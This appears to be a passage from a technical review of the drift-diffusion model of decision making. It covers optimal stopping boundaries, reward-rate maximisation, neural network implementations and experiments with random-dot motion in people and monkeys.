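For two pools, Zhang and Bogacz show that this requires the ratio λ1/λ2 to be the same at every motion strength. For example, strong motion might produce rates of 40 and 30, and weak motion rates of 20 and 15. Each spike would add 0.288 in both cases, but the spikes would arrive half as often with weak motion. In the table, however, the ratio of the MT rates rises from 1.2 to 2.3 while their sum stays almost constant. The assumption of a constant ratio is more natural for changes that scale all of a neuron's responses up or down together. The model of Beck and colleagues therefore solves the problem of unknown reliability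 in principle, but probably not for the dots.

Where the assumption does hold, the best stopping rule depends on the activity of all the neurons, not just the most active ones. *Optimal decision bounds for probabilistic population codes and time varying evidence* derives this from the result that the best policy is to stop at a certain belief, which may change with time. With a fixed ratio of 4/3, for example, spike counts of 30 against 20 and of 60 against 50 represent the same belief. An animal that stops at that belief stops with its most active pool at 30 in one case and at 60 in the other. An experimenter who recorded only the most active neurons would wrongly conclude that the animal had changed its stopping rule. But the firing of LIP neurons converges on a common level before a choice, so the simplest reading of those recordings doesn't fit this prediction.

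The same approach works when evidence becomes stronger or weaker during a trial. If the dots fade, spikes arrive less often but each keeps the same weight, so a running sum stays correct. A DDM observer would have to know how reliable the evidence was at each moment and weight it accordingly.

### Which networks of accumulators reduce to the DDM

Something still has to do the subtracting and the adding. The most widely studied candidate is the pair of leaky, mutually inhibiting units mentioned earlier, which Marius Usher and James McClelland proposed. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *How a biological decision network can implement a statistically optimal test*, derive the balance of leak and inhibition that it needs. Let y1 and y2 be the activities of the two units, I1 and I2 their average inputs from MT, k the rate at which activity leaks away and w the strength of the inhibition:

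dy1 = (I1 − ky1 − wy2)dt + c dW1

dy2 = (I2 − ky2 − wy1)dt + c dW2

The constant c is the amount of noise in each input. The first unit to reach a threshold Z determines the choice. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the difference D = y1 − y2, and adding them gives one for the sum S = y1 + y2:

dD = (I1 − I2 + (w − k)D)dt + √2 c dW

dS = (I1 + I2 − (k + w)S)dt + √2 c dW′

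Neither equation contains the other variable. If w = k, the term (w − k)D vanishes, and D follows a DDM with drift rate I1 − I2 and noise √2 c. If the leak k is stronger than the inhibition w, early evidence counts too little, and if it is weaker, early evidence counts too much.

The sum S matters because the thresholds apply to the individual units, not to the difference D. Since y1 = (S + D)/2, unit 1 reaches Z when D reaches 2Z − S. The sum rises at first and then settles around (I1 + I2)/(k + w), after which the boundary on D is nearly fixed. In one of the simulations by Bogacz and colleagues, with I1 = 2, I2 = 1.5, k = w = 1.5, c = 0.2 and Z = 1, the sum settles at about 1.17 and the boundary on D at about 0.83. The sum still fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the boundary varies slightly. If leak and inhibition are stronger but still equal, the sum settles faster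 and fluctuates less, so the network is close to optimal when the two are equal and strong.

Bogacz and colleagues checked this by holding the inhibition at 1, varying the leak, and setting the threshold each time so that the network had a 10% error rate. It decided fastest when leak and inhibition were equal. Moehlis and colleagues proved that a single accumulator whose total decays or grows on its own, as D does when leak and inhibition differ, cannot earn as much reward per unit of time as the DDM.

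Inhibition has to match the leak quite precisely for slow decisions. If activity leaks at a rate of 10 per second and inhibition is 10% too weak, the difference in activity between the competing populations leaks at a rate of 1 per second, so evidence from a second ago keeps only 37% of its weight. This has little effect on a 200-millisecond decision, but in a two-second decision most of the early evidence is lost. The equations are also linear, whereas real firing rates cannot fall below zero or rise without limit.

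Other circuits achieve the same result. Each MT pool could excite one unit and inhibit the other equally. Both units would then receive the difference between the pools directly, and if neither leaks, their activity would be exactly mirrored. Alternatively, both units could excite a common group of inhibitory neurons, which suppresses both equally. This inhibition cancels in the difference, so each unit has to excite itself just enough to offset its own leak. In a race between units that do not interact, the difference between their totals also follows the DDM equation, but their sum S keeps growing. The boundary on the difference, 2Z − S, therefore falls throughout the trial instead of staying flat, at a speed that depends on the total input.

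### Where the noise enters

All these reductions assume that the noise comes from the input. If the accumulator adds its own noise of constant size, σ² increases, accuracy falls and each unit of x becomes less informative. But x still follows a DDM, and Wald's test on x is still the best policy for a decision maker who can observe only x.

Noise that depends on the state of the accumulator is another matter. Firing rates become more variable as they rise, and the linear drift, linear infinitesimal variance (LDLIV) model builds this into the accumulator. Each option has its own accumulator X, which follows

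dX = (q − pX)dt + s√X dW

Evidence arrives at rate q and decays at rate p, and the variance of the noise is proportional to the current activity X. The noise shrinks as X approaches zero, so activity never becomes negative and the model needs no artificial floor. But an ideal observer of X would give more weight to changes that happened while activity was low and the noise was small, so, unlike in the DDM, two paths that end at the same level can support different beliefs. The LDLIV accumulators also race without inhibiting each other. The model describes neurons more realistically than the DDM does, but it loses the DDM's claim to be optimal. Some physiology favours independent accumulators. In the superior colliculus, the last stage before an eye movement, Roger Ratcliff and colleagues found no sign that neurons for the unchosen option were suppressed when the monkey responded, although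 mutual inhibition predicts such suppression.

Jaffard, Mezzadri and colleagues (2025), in *Spiking Neural Models for Decision-Making Tasks with Learning*, compare a spiking model with a diffusion model in which each option has its own accumulator. In their Poisson model, each option has a spike counter, and the first counter to reach a threshold determines the choice. In the matching diffusion model, the evidence for each option is μt + √μ B(t), where B is standard Brownian motion. The noise scales with the square root of the drift rate because a Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. They prove that the two models can be built from the same source of randomness so that they give very similar choices and response times. They then prove a similar result for a network in which each spike changes the chance of further spikes in other neurons, and which learns its connection strengths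 from information available at each connection. This network approximates a diffusion with correlated noise. Both theorems concern races between accumulators, so they don't show that spiking neurons carry out Wald's test. They do help with Stone's worry about how people could learn the distribution of the evidence, since a network can learn the drift rates.

Researchers also disagree about whether stronger motion raises the average of the momentary evidence or reduces its noise. Bitzer and Kiebel (2015), in *The Brain Uses Reliability of Stimulus Information when Making Perceptual Decisions*, assume that it reduces the noise. In their model, measurements average +1 or −1 at every motion strength, and the brain multiplies each one by an estimate of its reliability before adding them up. The drift rate can therefore differ between motion strengths only if the brain's reliability estimate does.

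Bitzer and Kiebel fitted three versions of the DDM to 15,937 trials from two monkeys. The monkeys' accuracy rose from 63% to 99% as motion strength rose from 3.2% to 25.6%. The behavioural data alone could not distinguish the versions, because they fix drift rate, noise and boundary only up to a common scale. The version with the same drift rate at every motion strength needed very different boundaries for weak and strong motion. Recordings from the same experiment showed firing rates ramping to a common level, which rules this version out. They conclude that the brain estimates reliability within a few hundred milliseconds at most, even when motion strength changes unpredictably between trials.

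The recordings rule out a constant drift rate, but the conclusion about reliability depends on the assumption that motion strength changes only the noise. The MT rates in the table suggest that it mainly changes the signal, because the difference between the pools quadruples while the variance barely changes. If so, the drift rate rises with motion strength because the input does, and the brain does not have to estimate reliability.

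Spike noise may also explain some of the variation between trials that the extended DDM simply assumes. In *A Spiking Neural Model of Decision Making and the Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off*, Duggins and Eliasmith (2024) simulated a network of spiking neurons that accumulates evidence to a threshold, and compared it with four data sets. They kept each simulated person's parameters constant across trials, so the variation came only from spikes and the communication between neurons. Fitted only to response times, the network reproduced each person's distribution of them and also predicted accuracy. When motion was strong, it took longer on error trials than on correct ones, as the real observers did. An extra parameter lets the network use the absolute as well as the relative evidence for each option, so it is partly a race model rather than a pure DDM.

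## Many trials in a limited time

Wald's theorem determines the shape of the boundary but not its height. The height depends on c, the penalty per unit of time, which so far has been arbitrary. In most experiments this penalty arises because each extra second spent on one choice delays the next trial by a second. Gold and Shadlen therefore proposed that decision makers choose the boundary that maximizes reward per unit of time. An experimenter can fix this objective in advance by choosing the rewards and delays.

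### The reward rate and the best boundary

Suppose a correct answer earns one unit and an error earns nothing. The next stimulus appears after a delay D, and an error adds an extra delay E, a common mild penalty in animal experiments. With error rate p, mean decision time DT and non-decision time T0,

reward rate = (1 − p)/(DT + T0 + D + pE)

The best boundary is easier to find from the inverse, the average time per correct answer. Let r be the number of errors per correct answer, p/(1 − p), which in the DDM equals exp(−2μB/σ²). Then

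time per correct answer = (T0 + D) + rW + (1 − r)B/μ

where W = T0 + D + E is the time that an error trial takes up apart from the decision. The first term is the wait that comes with the correct answer itself, which no boundary can shorten. A higher boundary reduces rW, the waiting caused by errors, but increases the last term, the time spent deciding. The total is smallest when

exp(2μB/σ²) − 1 = (2μ²/σ²)(W − B/μ)

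Bogacz and colleagues derived this condition and proved that it has exactly one solution. When μ = σ = 1, it becomes exp(2B) + 2B = 1 + 2W. The table lists the solutions for several values of W, assuming no extra delay after errors.

| W | Best boundary | Error rate | Mean decision time | Correct answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.22 | 39% | 0.05 s | 67 |
| 2 s | 0.65 | 21% | 0.37 s | 20 |
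| 5 s | 1.09 | 10% | 0.87 s | 9 |
| 10 s | 1.45 | 5% | 1.30 s | 5 |

The best policy is close to guessing when trials follow quickly, because an error matters little, and more careful when each trial brings a long wait. The reward rate also takes the place of the constant c in the earlier condition, sinh(2B) + 2B = 1/c. With W at 2 seconds, the decision maker earns 0.33 units per second, and setting c = 0.33 gives the same boundary of 0.65.

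D and E appear in the condition only as a sum, so a 2-second delay after every response calls for the same boundary as a half-second delay after every response plus an extra 1.5 seconds after errors. The two schedules feel very different, but both impose a 2-second delay after an error.

If one direction is more common, both boundaries shift, but the best distance between them hardly changes. Beyond a certain imbalance, one boundary reaches the starting point, and the best policy is to choose the more common direction without looking at the stimulus. With μ = σ = 1 and W = 2 seconds, this happens when one direction is correct on more than about 76% of trials.

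### The optimal performance curve

The drift rate and the boundary are hidden, but the error rate and decision time are not. Solving the two DDM formulas for the hidden quantities gives

B/μ = DT/(1 − 2p)

μ²/σ² = (1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p)/(2DT)

Substituting these into the condition for the best boundary removes μ, σ and B, and leaves

DT/W = 1/[1/(p ln((1 − p)/p)) + 1/(1 − 2p)]

This is the optimal performance curve. For each error rate, it gives the share of W that a reward-maximising decision maker should spend deciding.

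| Error rate | Best decision time as a share of W |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 18% | 19% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 40% | 9% |

Very easy choices need little time, and very hard ones are not worth the time, so an observer should deliberate longest at an intermediate difficulty, where the error rate is about 18%. If the observer uses the same boundary at every difficulty, decision times instead keep rising as the evidence gets weaker.

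The curve avoids the objection that a fitted boundary always looks optimal for some cost of time, because the experimenter sets that cost through W and the formula has no free parameters to adjust to the data. The same curve applies to people of different ability and to tasks of different difficulty, so an experimenter can plot all the data on one graph.

The test has two weak points. First, decision time depends on an estimate of non-decision time. If W is 1 second and the error rate is 5%, the best decision time is 0.13 seconds, so underestimating non-decision time by 50 milliseconds would make an optimal person look about 40% too slow. Second, the curve assumes the simple DDM. Bogacz and colleagues calculated that drift variability lowers the curve and a variable starting point raises it, and that in both cases its shape differs between tasks.

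### What people do

*Learning to maximize reward rate* credits Simen and colleagues (2009) with the first experiment on whether people can learn the best boundary. It reports that people judged moving dots in four-minute blocks, however many trials they completed, and that the task parameters included the delay before the next stimulus. *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents* (Holmes and Cohen, 2014) reports that they earned 97 to 99% of the maximum reward on average. According to *Optimal or not; depends on the task* (Evans, Bennett and Brown, 2019), their boundaries at long delays were close to the best height but still somewhat too high.

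Reward changes slowly near its peak, so comparing a person's boundary with the optimal one is a stricter test than comparing their reward with the maximum. In the example with W at 2 seconds, someone who used a boundary of 0.95 instead of the optimal 0.65 would still earn 97% of the maximum. With W at 10 seconds, someone who used 0.65 instead of 1.45 would make four times as many errors and still earn 90%.

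Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested the height of people's decision thresholds. Twenty people judged the direction of moving dots, and another 60 judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a grid. Each correct answer earned a cent, and the top earner in each group of 20 won $100. Depending on the block, the delay before the next trial was 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, or 0.5 seconds with 1.5 more after errors.

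As predicted, people were slower and more accurate when the delay was longer. But they did not treat the last two schedules alike, and their boundaries were generally too high. In the grid task, average boundaries were significantly above the best height in seven of the eight conditions. Decision times rose and fell with error rate as the curve predicts, peaking at error rates of 15 to 20%, but were too long throughout.

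The 30% of people who earned the most were close to the curve. This shows that some people behave as the theory predicts, but not that they were aiming to, since people whose boundaries happen to be near the best height will tend to earn more. A few participants found a better strategy that the experimenters had not intended. They held a key down, which gave a response time of zero and an error rate near 50%. With a half-second delay, this earns one cent per second, while a person who is 95% correct with a response time of 0.6 seconds earns 0.86 cents. The experimenters then made everyone release the keys between trials.

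Practice reduces the excess caution. In *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010) trained 17 people for 13 to 15 daily sessions, with motion strengths of 0, 4, 8, 16 and 32% in separate five-minute blocks. People became faster over the first sessions without losing accuracy. From about the sixth session, their decision times were indistinguishable from the optimal curve at the three highest strengths, but they remained too slow at 0 and 4%.

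A likely reason is that people used one boundary for several difficulties. Model comparisons were mixed, but a cross-validation usually favoured a single boundary for the three strongest motions. In the example with σ = 1 and W at 2 seconds, the best boundaries for drift rates of 1, 2 and 4 are 0.65, 0.67 and 0.51, and a shared boundary of 0.65 loses less than 1% of the reward at any of them. The loss is larger when the motion is so weak that it is better to guess. For a drift rate of zero, the best boundary is zero, and a boundary of 0.65 loses 17% of the reward.

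### Fixed time and fixed numbers of trials

All of these experiments limited the time in each block, so maximising the reward rate also maximised the total reward. If the number of trials is fixed instead, a person who wants the most reward should be as accurate as possible, however long it takes.

Two earlier comparisons of the designs disagreed. Starns and Ratcliff (2012) gave people a numerical judgement at three levels of difficulty, in blocks of either 30 seconds or 40 trials. Most people were too cautious, especially on hard trials, but those with fixed time came closer to the best boundary. But only the fixed-time group had instructions to maximise the reward rate. Evans and Brown (2017) gave both groups similar instructions for a dot task and found the opposite. Their participants who received specific advice after each block on how to improve came close to the best boundary, though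 they were slightly too cautious.

To resolve the conflict, Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, ran three online experiments with the dot task and analysed data from 341 people. Blocks lasted 60 seconds or 40 trials. In the first two experiments, they varied whether people were told to maximise the reward rate, and each error added a second of waiting. People with a fixed number of trials were at least as close to the best boundary as those with a fixed time. The evidence for any advantage was mostly weak to moderate.

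In the third experiment, Taylor and colleagues removed the extra wait and told only the fixed-time group to pursue the reward rate and ignore errors. That group came closer to the optimum than the other group. The data were 4.2 times as probable if the fixed-time group was closer as if the other group was (a Bayes factor of 4.2). A simpler diffusion model gave weak evidence of no difference. In all three experiments, every group was too cautious on average.

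This similarity between the groups is hard to reconcile with people maximising any kind of reward, because doing so would require very different levels of caution in the two designs. However, the researchers excluded 91 of their 434 recruits because they scored below 60% correct. Some of those excluded may have been guessing quickly, so the remaining sample may look more cautious than the full one.

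Evans, Bennett and Brown tested the idea that people bring a default level of caution to every task. They lengthened the delay after errors, which raises the optimal boundary, and in one such design people's average boundary matched the optimal one. If people hardly adjust their caution, whether they look optimal depends mainly on the delays the experimenter chose.

### A case of too little caution

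People are sometimes not cautious enough. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which seven people judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead, using a visual pattern of motion, their sense of balance or both. All but one earned more than 90% of the best possible reward rate, compared with 70 to 75% for immediate guessing, but their boundaries were consistently below the best height.

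Trials were about 6 seconds apart, and with waits that long, even a boundary far from the best one gives nearly the maximum reward. Participants were not paid for correct answers and got no feedback during the main experiment, so Drugowitsch and colleagues had to assume that being correct was worth the same to participants on every trial.

People's boundaries were close to the best height where a small error would reduce reward a lot, but far from it where the error would reduce reward only a little. This suggests incomplete learning, because the same pattern would appear if people adjusted their boundaries by following improvements in reward and stopped early. People also used different boundaries on interleaved trials depending on which senses were available, so they can change the boundary quickly.

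### Why most people are too cautious

One explanation is that people value accuracy for its own sake. In the modified criterion, each error subtracts q from the reward, so the reward rate becomes ((1 − p) − qp)/(DT + W) when there is no extra delay after errors. With μ = σ = 1 and W at 2 seconds, a q of 0.5 raises the best boundary from 0.65 to about 0.93. Some value of q can account for almost any single error rate and decision time, but the explanation becomes testable when one q has to fit many conditions, because it then predicts a curve of a particular shape. Balci and colleagues found that q fell over the first nine sessions and then stayed at about 0.2. Perhaps people start out expecting errors to be punished and gradually learn that the only penalty is lost time.

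Another possibility is that people misjudge the delays. Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes (2010) assumed that a person knows W only to within a fraction α and chooses the boundary that does best in the worst case, which is the longest delay. The person therefore acts as if W were (1 + α) times as long. This stretches the whole optimal curve upwards by that factor but leaves its peak at an error rate of 18%, whereas the modified criterion moves the peak towards higher error rates. Holmes and Cohen report that the stretched curve fitted the 2010 data best.

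Balci and colleagues also measured timing ability separately by asking participants to reproduce time intervals. Those with less consistent timing were further from the optimal curve. Timing consistency explained the deviations better than q did, but the correlation comes from 17 people and does not show that poor timing caused the caution.

The size of the effect is a problem for this explanation. To justify a boundary of 0.95 instead of 0.65, a person would have to treat a 2-second wait as if it lasted 3.8 seconds. The lowest-earning tenth of participants in 2010 took about ten times as long to decide as other people, and no plausible timing error would produce that.

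Setting the boundary too high also loses less reward than setting it too low by the same amount. With W at 2 seconds, a boundary 0.6 above the best one loses 9% of the reward, and one 0.6 below it loses 21%. People who are unsure of the best height, or who cannot hold their boundary steady, should therefore err towards a higher boundary. People can also discover more easily that they are too hasty than that they are too careful, because the reward changes more noticeably below the best boundary.

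However, the resulting bias is small. If the boundary is 0.3 above its average on half the trials and 0.3 below on the rest, the best average boundary is only about 0.73. This explanation also predicts too much caution in the heading task, where Drugowitsch and colleagues found too little. An experimenter could test it by measuring how much each person's boundary varies and checking whether people with more variable boundaries are more cautious.

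The last explanation is that adjusting the boundary takes effort. Holmes and Cohen suggest that Balci's participants kept one boundary because changing it in every block would have gained them very little. This accounts for the slow responses to the weakest motion, but not for boundaries that are too high even when difficulty never changes. Without a separate measure of effort, this explanation can also fit almost any failure to adjust. A stronger test would be to make the same adjustment worth more money and see whether people then make it.

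*Of monkeys and men* also points out that these studies fitted only flat boundaries, although drift rates may vary between trials even within a block of constant difficulty.

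## Motion of unknown strength and falling boundaries

Most random-dot experiments mix strong and weak motion at random, so the observer doesn't know at the start of a trial how good the evidence will be. Wald's theorem does not cover this case, because elapsed time now helps the observer judge how strong the motion is. An observer who has watched for two seconds without a clear lead is probably looking at weak motion and will learn little by watching longer.

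In *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012) worked out the best policy for this case. They then ran the calculation in reverse to estimate the cost of each moment of watching from the behaviour of monkeys and people.

### Why the same evidence means less later on

Suppose the drift rate μ on each trial comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σμ². The sign of μ is the direction of motion and its size is the strength, so weak motion is more common than strong. The drift rate stays the same throughout a trial, and the noise σ is 1.

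If the accumulated evidence is x after t seconds, the likelihood of a drift rate μ is proportional to exp(μx − μ²t/2). Multiplying this by the prior, exp(−μ²/(2σμ²)), gives another normal distribution, with mean x/(t + 1/σμ²) and variance 1/(t + 1/σμ²). The belief that the motion is rightward is the share of this distribution above zero:

g = Φ(x/√(t + 1/σμ²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The prior has the same effect as 1/σμ² extra seconds of watching in which the evidence summed to zero, or a sixteenth of a second if σμ² is 16.

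The table uses σμ² = 16. The middle column gives the observer's belief when x is 1, and the last column gives the x needed for a belief of 90%.

| Time | Belief if x = 1 | x needed for a belief of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 99% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 s | 91% | 0.96 |
| 1 s | 83% | 1.32 |
| 2 s | 76% | 1.84 |
| 4 s | 69% | 2.58 |

If x reaches 1 after a tenth of a second, the evidence is arriving fast, so the motion is probably strong and the direction clear. The same total after four seconds could easily be noise. But when the strength is known, an x of 1 supports the same belief at any time (88% for μ = 1).

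A constant boundary on evidence is therefore a falling boundary on belief. To be equally sure on every trial, an observer would have to raise the boundary on evidence as each trial went on. So it matters whether a "falling boundary" falls on evidence or only on belief.

The formula still holds when the observer has boundaries and has not yet reached one. The probability of any particular path of evidence depends on μ only through the path's end point and duration, so once x and t are known, not having stopped yet adds no information about μ. The same two numbers also give the best estimate of the strength, x/(t + 1/σμ²). The observer can therefore use one boundary that changes with time for all strengths, without judging the difficulty separately and picking a boundary to suit it.

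### Bellman's equation with a clock

When the strength is known, the value of a decision maker's position depends only on belief. Now it depends on time as well:

V(g, t) = max{g, 1 − g, average of V(g′, t + δt) − cδt}

As with the coin, the three terms are the expected payoffs from giving one answer now, giving the other now, and continuing for a short interval δt, which costs cδt.

Each value depends on the values one step later, so the solution works backward from a time T so late that the observer would certainly have answered by then. At T the only options are to answer "right" or "left", so V(g, T) is the larger of g and 1 − g. Bellman's equation then gives the values at T − δt, those give the values at T − 2δt, and so on back to the start of the trial. At each time, the boundary is the belief at which answering and continuing to watch are equally good. The formula for g converts this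 belief into a boundary on x.

Drugowitsch and colleagues did this with about 500 levels of belief and 5-millisecond steps. They started from T = 10 seconds to find the boundary for the first two seconds, and a later T made no noticeable difference.

### Why the best boundary falls

The best boundary on belief falls towards one half over time, even if every second of delay carries the same penalty. Suppose σμ² = 16 and two observers are both 60% sure, one after half a second and the other after two seconds. If each watches for another tenth of a second and then answers, the first observer's chance of being correct rises by about 5 percentage points and the second's by about 1. The penalty for the extra time is the same for both, so the second observer should settle for less certainty.

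In continuous time, belief follows

dg = φ(z)/√(t + 1/σμ²) dW, where z = Φ⁻¹(g)

and φ is the standard normal density. When the strength was known, the size of the changes in belief depended only on g. Here it also shrinks with time, because a trial that is still undecided is more and more likely to be a hard one. Setting the gain from one more instant equal to its cost gives a simple result for late in the trial. Once the best boundary is close to one half, it exceeds one half by about 1/(4πct). If c is 0.5, the observer should answer at a belief of about 58% after two seconds and 54% after four. On evidence, this boundary is about 0.2/(c√t), so with a normal prior the boundary on evidence falls too.

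Drugowitsch and colleagues found that three things make the boundary fall faster:

- *Harder tasks.* If σμ² is small, even the strongest trials are fairly weak, and the observer has less to gain by waiting.
- *Short waits between trials.* For an observer who maximises the reward rate ρ, each second of watching costs c + ρ instead of c. Shorter waits raise ρ, which makes it more attractive to give up on a hard trial and start the next one, which may be easier.
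- *A cost that rises during the trial.* This lowers the boundary even when the strength is known.

The reward rate ρ depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on ρ. We can solve for both by guessing ρ, computing the best policy, and checking the value of being at the start of a trial after subtracting ρ for each second that passes. If ρ is right, this value is the same at the start of every trial, and we can set it to zero for convenience. If the calculation gives a nonzero value, we adjust ρ and repeat.

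### Deadlines

A deadline can make the boundary fall even when the observer knows the motion strength and the penalty for each second is the same. Frazier and Yu (2008), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, considered a trial that ends at a time the observer cannot predict exactly, because the experimenter may vary the deadline or the observer may be unsure how much time has passed. The penalty is 1 for an error, c for each time step, and d for missing the deadline, where d is at least 0.5 so that guessing is never worse than missing it.

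They proved that the range of beliefs in which the observer should keep watching never widens as time passes. The proof requires that, as long as the deadline has not come, the chance of it coming within the next few steps never falls. This is true of fixed deadlines and of uniformly, normally or exponentially distributed ones. It is not true if the deadline comes either very early or much later, because the chance falls once the early danger has passed, and the observer can then be more careful.

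Frazier and Yu also state that the two boundaries must eventually meet whenever the deadline is certain to come at some point. Their proof assumes that the chance of the deadline coming on the next step rises towards 1, and the claim can fail without that assumption. If the chance is always 1 in 100, for example, the risk of being cut off acts like a fixed penalty for each step. An observer at step 200 then has the same prospects as one at step 1 with the same belief, so the best boundaries are flat.

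In Frazier and Yu's simulations, each observation pointed to the correct answer 55% of the time, and the deadline came after 40 steps on average. The boundaries fell slowly at first and closed shortly before the deadline was likely to come. They closed earlier when the deadline was less predictable or the penalty for missing it was larger, though the effect of the penalty grew only with its logarithm. Frazier and Yu predict that people with a poorer sense of time will answer sooner and less accurately.

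### Mixtures of easy and hard trials

*Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) removes both the deadline and the penalty for watching. The decision maker's only goal is to maximize the reward rate. The evidence is a series of ups and downs, like tosses of a biased coin, and x is the number of ups minus the number of downs. The share of observations that point the right way is large on an easy trial and close to half on a hard one. The next table shows the best boundaries when the wait between trials is as long as 150 observations.

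| Share of observations that point the right way | Best boundary on the lead |
|---|---|
| 70% on every trial | 5 throughout |
| 50% on every trial | 0, so guess at once |
| 70% on half the trials, 50% on the rest | 4 at first, falling to 0 by observation 44 |
| 70% on half the trials, 60% on the rest | 5 for at least the first 50 observations |
| 95% on half the trials, 60% on the rest | 4 at first, rising to 6 |

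The longer a trial lasts, the more likely it is to be hard, so the boundary moves towards the height that would be best if every trial were hard. If the hard trials carry no information, that height is zero and the boundary falls. In the third row, a lead of 4 gives a belief of 81% after four observations but only 58% after 30, because by then the trial is probably one of the uninformative ones. Malhotra and colleagues proved that the boundary must eventually reach zero if some trials carry no information.

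In the last row, hard trials are worth some extra time. Easy trials almost always end after a few observations, so the decision maker can answer early with a lead of 4. Later, a lead of 4 is too small, because the trial is probably hard and each observation gives less information. The boundary on evidence therefore rises from a lead of 4 after four observations to a lead of 6 after 20, while belief at the boundary falls from 97% to 92%.

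Malhotra and colleagues found that the boundary on evidence fell appreciably only when some trials were extremely hard or impossible. For the mixture of six motion strengths that Palmer and colleagues used, from 0 to 51.2%, they estimated that the best boundary on evidence was nearly flat over a wide range of waits. This estimate is rough, because nobody knows how many observations per second a person takes from moving dots, or how informative each one is. Malhotra and colleagues chose values that reproduced people's error rates. If the estimate is right, a person who cared only about maximising the reward rate in that experiment would behave almost like a DDM with flat boundaries on evidence.

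Mixed difficulty also changes how much prior expectations should count. If strength is known and one answer is more common, the best policy shifts both boundaries by a fixed amount. With the mixture of 70% and 50% trials, the shift should grow during the trial. Evidence that is still unclear after a long time is probably worthless, so the decision maker should choose the more common answer. If "up" is correct on 70% of trials, for example, the best choice eventually becomes "up" even when x is slightly negative.

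The same logic determines when the decision maker should skip a trial. Skipping is never worthwhile if all trials are equally hard, since the next one will be no better. If difficulty varies, it is best to skip after a long time with little evidence either way, provided that skipping causes only a short delay. In one calculation, the decision maker should sometimes skip if this means a wait of 20 observations, but never if it means a wait of 40.

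### Reliability that changes within a trial

So far the motion strength has been constant within a trial. Outside the laboratory, the quality of evidence often changes from moment to moment, as when a car comes out of fog. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Optimal decision-making with time-varying evidence reliability*, let the reliability τ of the evidence wander at random around an average. The momentary evidence is then

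dx = z dt + (1/√τ) dW

where z is +1 or −1 depending on the correct answer. The best way to combine the evidence is to weight each piece by its reliability at that moment before adding it to the total.

The best boundary on belief then depends on current reliability but not on past reliability or elapsed time. The boundary is higher when the evidence is good, because the decision maker can quickly become more certain. When the evidence is poor and likely to stay poor for a while, it is better to answer with less certainty. If reliability changes very quickly, its current value is a poor predictor of its future value, so the boundary hardly depends on it.

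They compared this policy with two simpler ones, each with its boundary set at the best height. A standard DDM, which adds up the evidence without weighting it, does almost as well as the best policy when reliability changes slowly. When reliability changes quickly and by large amounts, the best policy can earn more than twice as much. A constant boundary on belief, with correctly weighted evidence, does well when reliability changes quickly but badly when it changes slowly.

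The boundary doesn't depend on time because the decision maker always knows the current reliability exactly. In this model, reliability sets the size of the noise, which an observer can measure almost instantly, as in Zhang and Bogacz's simulations with normally distributed samples. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget acknowledge that this exact knowledge comes from an idealised description of the noise. A real observer has to estimate reliability from a limited number of spikes, so elapsed time would probably still matter.

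*The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* (2016) suggests that observers do not adjust fully for noise. Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen changed the dot display so that motion-sensitive neurons responded more noisily, without favouring either direction. People and monkeys then decided faster and were more confident. A DDM predicts this if the observer treats the evidence as equally reliable, because larger random swings reach the boundary sooner. An observer who gave noisy evidence less weight would have become less confident.

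### Inferring the cost of watching

The theory of Drugowitsch and colleagues turns a cost function c(t) into a boundary. They also worked in reverse, inferring the cost function from the boundary, with data from two earlier experiments that used the random-dot task. In one, monkeys B and N completed 2,615 and 3,534 trials. In the other, by Palmer and colleagues, six highly practised people completed about 560 trials each. All saw six motion strengths in random order and answered when they were ready.

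The monkeys received liquid for correct answers, but no sooner than 0.8 seconds (monkey B) or 1.2 seconds (monkey N) after the dots appeared. An animal that answered correctly before then had to wait for the liquid. The people heard whether they were right, and their pay did not depend on their performance.

The first of the method's three steps was to fit a DDM whose boundary could take almost any smooth shape over time but had to be the same for every motion strength. The drift rate was proportional to motion strength. Non-decision time could vary, and for the monkeys the model included a share of trials with random answers.

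Next, they worked out the belief at which each observer stopped. Observers don't report this belief, but it must match their accuracy if they have an accurate model of the task. For example, if 80% of the decisions such an observer makes at a certain time are right, the observer was 80% sure when making them.

Finally, they used Bellman's equation to find the cost of watching. At the boundary, answering now and watching a little longer are equally good, so the cost of watching for another instant must equal the expected gain from it. They assumed that the observer would never watch beyond the last observed decision time and worked backwards from there, adjusting the reward rate until the results were consistent. To check the method, they simulated 6,000 trials for each of three known cost functions (constant, linear and quadratic in time). The method recovered all three, except in the first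 tenth of a second.

### What the cost looked like

The inferred cost was roughly constant at first and then rose. It began to climb steeply about 0.4 seconds into the decision for monkey B and at about 0.65 seconds for monkey N. For the people, the pooled estimate stayed level for about 0.2 seconds, dipped slightly for 0.15 seconds and then rose almost in a straight line, about a fifth as fast as monkey B's and half as fast as monkey N's. Nobody knows how much an error bothers an observer, but repeating the analysis with an error penalty of zero, one or two times the reward for a correct answer did not change the shape of the cost function much.

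Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that the cost is the effort of paying attention. In the monkeys, the cost started to rise close to the minimum reward time, which differed between the two animals. A fixed metabolic cost of running the brain would not depend on the experimenter's schedule, so they propose that the animals spread their effort so that watching took little effort until the reward became available. The people had no minimum reward time, but their cost also rose, so the schedule alone cannot explain the rise.

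The monkeys' behaviour provides some evidence, independent of the model, that watching has a cost. Monkey B made 51% of its decisions before the minimum reward time, and monkey N made 92%. Answering early did not bring the reward or the next trial any sooner, so without a cost of watching, the monkeys would have given up accuracy for no benefit. But they may also have answered early because they had not worked out the schedule and were using a boundary out of habit.

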